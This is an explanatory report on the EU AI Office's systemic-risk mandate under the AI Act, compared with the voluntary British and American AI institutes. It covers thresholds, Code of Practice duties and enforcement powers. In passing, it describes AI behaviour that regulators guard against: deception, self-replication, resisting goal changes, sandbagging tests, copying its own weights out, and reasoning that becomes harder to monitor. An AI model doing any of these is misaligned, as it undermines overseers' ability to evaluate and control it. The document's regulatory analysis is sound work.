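# The EU AI Office's systemic-risk mandate compared with the voluntary AI institutes of Britain and the United States

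## What are the EU AI Office and the British and American AI institutes?

The EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that examine the most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons. All three were founded between November 2023 and January 2024. The British and American bodies test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises model developers under a binding law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

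The British institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one has had three names in three years. "The UK institute" and "the US center" are simpler and stay accurate even if the official names change.

The EU AI Office may outlast the other two bodies because it is backed by a law. But a law can back a body in two quite different ways, as the origins of the three bodies show.

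### The UK institute

In April 2023 the British Prime Minister and his Technology Secretary announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government with an initial £100 million. In November they turned it into an institute through a policy paper, without an act of Parliament or a vote. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented her department's paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. It announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute that day and keep its research team, chair (Ian Hogarth) and advisory board.

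The department gave the institute three initial jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias and disinformation, the strength of developers' safeguards, and loss of human control, for example through a system that deceives its operators or copies itself.

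The department said the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its work would depend on access to the companies' models, which ministers did not guarantee. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

Ministers also promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. They called the institute permanent, but none of these commitments bound a later government. The paper's web page now carries a notice that it was published under the Conservative government of 2022 to 2024.

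### The US center

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported that Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in a speech on 1 November 2023. She spoke at the US Embassy in London on the opening day of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was hosting at Bletchley Park. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, earlier that week. An executive order is a president's instruction to government departments. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it.

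Biden's order gave the Department of Commerce a list of duties. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was meant to support those duties, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The department created it at Biden's direction, without Congress's involvement. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* gave the same account of its origin.

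The U.S. Department of Commerce placed the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first tasks reflect NIST's work on standards, whereas the British paper reads more like the plan for a laboratory. According to the department's announcement, the institute was to help develop standards for testing models and making them safe and secure, set standards for authenticating AI-generated material, and give researchers somewhere to test for emerging risks.

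The center is still part of the Commerce Department, though perhaps less self-contained than before. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

### The AI Office

The AI Office rests on two legal acts. The first is the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. The AI Act was not yet law, but negotiators had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, and the Commission wanted preparations to start at once.

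The Act, Regulation 2024/1689, followed a few months later. The European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, did so on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and the Commission cannot repeal one by itself.

The 2024 decision gave the Office the job of building tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. The Office was to concentrate on very large models with systemic risk, which the Act defines, roughly, as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It was also to monitor for unforeseen risks, investigate possible breaches of the rules and help the Commission prepare its decisions.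 But the same decision requires the Office to support the faster development and use of AI in Europe and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

The Office's organisation chart still reflects both halves of that brief. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff in six units. One unit is called "AI Safety", and others deal with robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". The total includes many people who do not work on frontier models, which matters when comparing the Office's headcount with that of the UK institute.

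Despite its name, the AI Office is a department of the Commission and not an independent agency. Unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, it has no legal personality or management board of its own. It sits inside the Commission's Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology and works under that directorate's annual management plan. According to a footnote in its founding decision, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules either. It also started without its own budget. The Commission staffed it by redeploying officials and paid for the rest out of an existing technology programme.

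The AI Act did not change this. In the Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, the AI Office is "the Commission's function" of helping to implement and supervise the rules, and every mention of the Office counts as a mention of the Commission. Article 88, in the text of activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It then requires the Commission to entrust the work to the AI Office, "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". (National authorities police much of the rest of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model.)

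The Commission could therefore probably rename the Office, split it or fold it into another directorate, but the law would still require the Commission to supervise these models. The drawback of giving the Commission this duty is that the politicians who decide whether to use its powers have many other responsibilities, including trade relations with the country where most of the leading developers are based. An independent agency would be further removed from those concerns.

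### Existing in law and holding power over companies

A legislature can establish a body in law without giving it the power to compel companies. Congress founded NIST in 1901, and its legal existence is about as secure as an American agency's can be, yet it is a non-regulatory agency that works with the AI industry through voluntary standards and agreements. If Congress wrote the US center into a statute, the center would be harder to close, but it would still have to ask developers for access unless the statute also gave it the power to require it.

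The AI Office, which has existed since February 2024, also lacked enforcement powers for its first two and a half years. The duties of model providers (the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market) began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can now request information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

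| Body | Who can close it | If a developer refuses access to an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | The government of the day | The institute has to wait until the model is public |
| US center | The administration of the day | The center has to wait until the model is public |
| AI Office | The Commission can reorganise the department, but only Parliament and Council can remove the task | The Commission can use its legal powers once the provider's duties under the Act apply to the model |

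Anyone can examine a model once its developer sells access to it or posts it for download, and the US center has done so with Chinese models. The British and American institutes need the developer's consent to examine a model before release or to inspect the internals of a closed system.

### What it means for this work to last

The work of assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models, called the frontier-risk function here, is worth preserving whichever body does it and whatever that body is called. Its durability is how far it survives political change, which can be measured in four ways.

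- Legal existence: whether an act still in force creates the body or assigns the task to someone.
- Scope: which models and which risks the work covers. A minister can take a subject off the UK institute's list without touching anything else.
- Capacity: staff, money and access to models. Since the amendments of 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* has included a requirement of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the sum is still a political choice.
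- Use: whether the body actually runs tests, demands information or orders changes, and whether developers then do anything differently.

Legal existence and use should be scored separately, because they can move in opposite directions. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body kept its name and treaty basis after December 2019, but it could no longer take on new appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments and too few members remained. It would get a full score for legal existence and zero for use.

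The US center, by contrast, has kept testing models through two name changes. When the Commerce Secretary took "Safety" out of its name in June 2025, a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. After the second renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists model evaluations among the center's tasks, along with a completed assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It is less clear whether the scope of the testing has stayed the same. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the first renaming, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

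Arguments about these bodies often start with legal existence, probably because it is the easiest of the four to check, but it is also the least useful for judging whether anybody is testing models.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The British and American governments announce their AI Safety Institutes.
- 24 January 2024: The European Commission adopts the decision that creates the AI Office.
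- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: The British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
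- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), enters into force and amends the AI Act.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin to apply.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the US center takes its third name that autumn.

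## Which models and risks does the EU mandate cover, and what must providers do?

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and respect copyright. The much smaller number whose models carry systemic risk must also test those models for dangers and reduce any they find. The AI Office's work on frontier risk concerns only this smaller group, so the Act's criteria for systemic risk determine which providers that work covers.

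### The definitions

Article 3(63), quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into a variety of products, however the provider releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "generality", but the Commission suggested a rough one in guidelines of July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission looks for a model trained with at least 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model built only to forecast the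 weather would probably not qualify, however much computing went into it. The Commission conceded that its test can include models that are not general-purpose and miss some that are.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reprints the other two definitions. Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 may now fall far short of it without having changed.

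Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it. A model that let thousands of amateurs run cyberattacks that used to need experts would probably qualify, but a chatbot that gives one person bad legal advice would not.

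### The compute threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the classification rule as it stands after the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. A model legally has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the provider or the Commission can judge with benchmarks and similar tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because benchmark results can be disputed, the Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

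Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: six operations for each parameter and each training token. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Two of the six operations go on running the model forwards and four on working out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

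6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the threshold. It would cross the line after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its training. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text would need 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below. The rule covers only the first, largest stage of training, and since the Act counts cumulative compute, a provider has to add whatever it spends on later stages such as reinforcement learning.

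The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model could do this calculation before training starts. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it. In principle, the Commission should therefore hear about a large model long before the public does.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to substantiate the argument, the Commission must reject it and the classification stands. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, reads the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). If that reading is right, a provider could admit that its model is among the most capable and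 still contest the classification.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can do so even if the model is below the threshold or the provider never notified it. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

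### What the threshold misses

The Act's threshold counts only the computing used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that it excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. Developers can now get much better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computing their users can afford.

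Training compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cited efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation as reasons the threshold was already weakening in February 2025. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can reproduce much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. A distilled model that matched the most capable models would still meet the legal test of high-impact capabilities, but its provider would have to determine this from benchmarks and has little incentive to do so.

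Specialised models are another gap in coverage. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is "general-purpose", which seems the harder part to argue.

The mandate's most serious omission may be models that never reach the market. Henry Papadatos, who gave the code's drafters feedback, notes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the Act covers only models on the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research. He considers this gap crucial because such internal models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

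The threshold also has a practical weakness, because the companies themselves supply the compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that this is true of both the European and American thresholds.

The threshold can also cover too many models. It stays fixed as the frontier advances, and as computing gets cheaper, more models pass it without being near the frontier. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice warned about this in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, consider measures other than compute, and state publicly that the duties apply only to risks at the frontier of capability.

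The legislators expected the threshold to change. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls it an initial threshold for the Commission to adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 lets the Commission do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported that the Commission's research arm had released six studies on thresholds, reach and related questions, which could inform a revision. Yet the Digital Omnibus left the figure at 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26. That would exclude models that the current threshold covers needlessly, but it would also miss more distilled and specialised models unless the Commission became more willing to designate them individually.

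### How many providers are covered

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secret protection. As of December 2026 it does not appear to have published one, so outsiders have to estimate which models are covered.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of such models as "a handful of companies". The chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. That range is probably still about right for companies near the frontier. More than 15 companies could well have a model above 10^25 FLOP, and there are certainly more than 15 such models, since each large developer now releases several a year.

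### The four legal duties

Article 53 sets the transparency and copyright duties of all providers. Article 55, in the chapter of the Act that Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, adds four for providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
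- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers of models already on the market when these duties took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 55 is short. It does not list tests or define an acceptable risk, and much depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 provides the detail.

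### How binding the code is

Independent experts wrote the code in a process that the Commission organised. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those with systemic-risk duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

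The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, "demonstrate compliance through other means". Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also distinguishes the optional code from the compulsory law.

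Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that sign the code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. According to the safety chapter's statement of objectives, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so Papadatos's claim that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply, looks too strong.

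In practice the code also sets the standard for companies that have not signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from those requests that the Office expects each provider either to have signed the code or to be meeting the content of its three chapters in some other way. A non-signatory can choose its own method, but it will have to persuade officials who use the code as their reference.

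### Who signed, and who did not

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, had signed the Commission's AI code by the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. For frontier risk this is the chapter that counts, so xAI's partial signature is worth more here than it might seem.

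The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight names were gone and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the eight, which include Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, is a well-known developer of large models, and the Commission gives no reason on its page for their absence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remained on the list. xAI had still signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was still missing.

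Neither list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, the best-known Chinese developers. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed, which is fair if one counts the large American companies and Mistral. But the code's reach is weakest among developers who release their models for anyone to download, a group that has included Meta and the Chinese companies.

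### From framework to risk assessment

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document setting out how it will assess and reduce risk across its models. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the framework must describe when the company will run quick tests during development, which capability levels will trigger which safeguards, and who in the company is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year.

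Before each release the company carries out a full risk assessment, beginning with a list of the model's systemic risks. Four risks are always on that list:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making it much easier for a malicious person to build a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters mention deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes.
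- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This list is wider than the ones companies had been using. When the code came out, Papadatos found no company framework that properly covered all four risks. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

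The chapter's requirements for other harms are weaker. It names many, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and the environment, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. Signatories must draw on these examples when they list possible risks, but they decide for themselves which ones are systemic for their model. A company that concludes that none of them are systemic does not have to assess them further.

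Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes how the second category of risks went from "additional" to "optional" between drafts, amid pressure to reduce the demands on companies. The published text dropped the "optional" label but kept much of its effect.

The dispute is partly about the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk. The chairs read them as limiting the duties to dangers that come with frontier capability. Even weak models can produce discriminatory text, so on this reading discrimination is usually a matter for other laws. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the drafters had confused which models the Act covers with which risks providers must deal with. It said that capability decides whether a model is covered, but that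 the provider of a covered model must deal with all the systemic risks it creates. In the same month, CDT (2025), an American digital rights group, published a civil society letter adding that the Act requires this even where someone else has a legal duty to deal with the same risk.

The chairs' reading fits the wording of Article 3(65) better, since the phrase would otherwise add little to the definition. But the critics have a good point about fundamental rights, which the same definition lists beside public health and safety. Either way, the list of four risks is in the code, not the Act, so the Commission could approve a different list without going back to Parliament and the Council. This makes the scope of the EU's frontier work easier to change than the legal mandate for it.

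### Testing the model and deciding whether to release it

For each risk on its list, a signatory gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate". Samwald and colleagues require testers to work at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform when they detect a test. Testers should have access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

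Independent outside evaluators must also take part, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if it searched properly and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Models on the market before the code was published can serve as reference models unless there is reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The second exception probably matters little for a company's newest and strongest model, because the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

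The provider then compares the results with the criteria it set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a provider might set one tier at finding simple flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a company's network unaided. If a new model falls between the two, the provider must explain why its existing safeguards make the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something.

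If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

The company must also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and non-state attackers, whom the drafters picture as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. The minimum does not include state-backed hackers, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, because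 stealing it would give an attacker little.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

The company must document all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify its decision to release the model, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

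The report is due by the day of release, though the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The code contains no approval step, so a company can put a model on the market before anyone at the Office has read the report.

The chapter separates four jobs within the company: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how others manage it, and giving the board independent assurance. A company can satisfy this commitment by giving the monitoring job to a senior executive who does not also run research or products, and by making similar arrangements for the other three. The idea comes from banks and other industries where the people who take risks should not be the only ones who measure them. Providers seem to have found this part hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the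 EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers them a detailed checklist.

The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm. It is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
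| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

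The companies choose the risk tiers, the safety margin and the argument for why the remaining risk is tolerable. Papadatos, who admires the code overall, lists this among its gaps and contrasts it with aviation, where the American regulator sets the limit for aircraft makers at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies make value judgements throughout testing, not just in the final decision, and present them as technical ones. In one of her examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused tasks meant to measure what it could do, and testers could not tell from a refusal whether the model was unable or unwilling. OpenAI made the more cautious choice and counted refusals as successes. Another company could count the same refusals as failures and report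 a less dangerous model.

Her other example from Astra is more worrying. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but still released the model, relying mainly on its alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). Signatories must tell the AI Office when a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, but the code sets no point at which they would have to stop.

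Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish its own list of the points where companies make such judgements, so that each provider has to explain its choices at the same points and the Office can compare them. She does not want the EU to set fixed limits because she thinks they would become outdated too quickly. Her proposal seems sensible and would require few resources, though it would reveal bad choices without preventing them.

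In their statement on publication, the drafters wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, but they did not answer the objection directly. Papadatos gives the most likely reason for their restraint, which is that the science is too young to support standard thresholds for every risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI, in the EU or elsewhere, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

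The chapter does limit companies' freedom somewhat, because a company that has to write down its tiers in advance and send them unredacted to a regulator will find it harder to move them when a profitable model crosses one. But it can still set lenient tiers from the start, or revise its framework later if it records the change and the reason. The check on this is officials who can tell when a company's justification is wrong. In July 2025 the chairs thought the AI Office had too few such people, and asked for its AI Safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

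## What can the AI Office force a provider to do?

The Commission can demand documents from a provider, test its model, order it to change or withdraw the model, and fine it if it refuses. The Act does not empower the Commission to search a provider's offices or seize a model, so its leverage over a provider that will not comply depends on how much the fine would affect the company and how much the company wants to sell in Europe.

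Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act set out the powers. They range from mild to severe, but the Commission doesn't have to use them in that order. For example, it can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first testing the provider's model.

### How a case starts

The AI Office can monitor a provider without a particular reason. Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024) reproduces the provision that lets it monitor compliance, including whether companies that signed the code of practice follow it. Because monitoring alone requires nothing of providers, they have nothing to contest or refuse.

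Article 89 also gives "downstream providers", businesses that build AI systems on another company's model, the right to complain. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can report any breach of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. The Commission promises to examine complaints, but the Act does not oblige it to open a case. Downstream providers must give reasons and identify themselves, which may deter a software firm from reporting a developer whose model it depends on. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

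According to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), national authorities can also ask the Commission to act where their own work requires it, for example when they are investigating a product built on the model. Article 89 gives ordinary citizens no right to complain about a model's provider. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that they could complain to a national authority, which could then go to the Commission, but that reading is unconfirmed.

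Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority for an alert, so at least 31 members must agree.

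The Office then has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first, so a decision can come more than two weeks after the alert is submitted. The Office must inform the AI Board before acting. The provider has no right to a hearing at this stage.

Panel members must be independent of AI companies, but the Commission appoints them and decides whether to renew their two-year terms. Their alerts still carry more weight than a complaint, because officials have to make a decision in response.

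### Demanding information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

The scientific panel can also prompt a request if a third of its members (20 of 60) support it. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

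When the Commission requests information, a provider can argue that it has already supplied it, or that the Commission doesn't need it to assess compliance. The provider can answer through lawyers, but it remains responsible if the answer is wrong. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the request or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. The fine for incomplete or misleading answers matters a lot, because a company is more likely to send officials a selective account of its tests than to send nothing.

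### Testing the model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations. It can check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert, without having to show that the documents were inadequate. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which has no veto.

The Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the powers took effect, also lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights (its learned parameters) and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while testers interact with it. The access can be as extensive as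 any the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see what the testers are doing. Otherwise, the provider could learn which questions they ask and train its next model to answer them well. The provider must not slow the testers down with technical restrictions, and the Commission can specify how fast the model has to respond.

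Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best candidates, since people who can test frontier models often learned how by working with the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

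The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. The provider can also argue that the access goes beyond what the evaluation needs, or ask for more time. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

### Requiring changes or withdrawal

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

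- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

A provider that ignores a request from the AI Office can be fined. artificialintelligenceact.eu links this to the provider's general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3).

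The first item oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider has tested its model badly, the Commission can fine the provider for breaking Article 55, but it can apparently require new safeguards only after its own evaluation. It can require withdrawal without an evaluation, as long as it considers this "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs less evidence to remove a model than to ask for a better filter on it. A provider's lawyers would raise this inconsistency, and a court would probably not accept the literal reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

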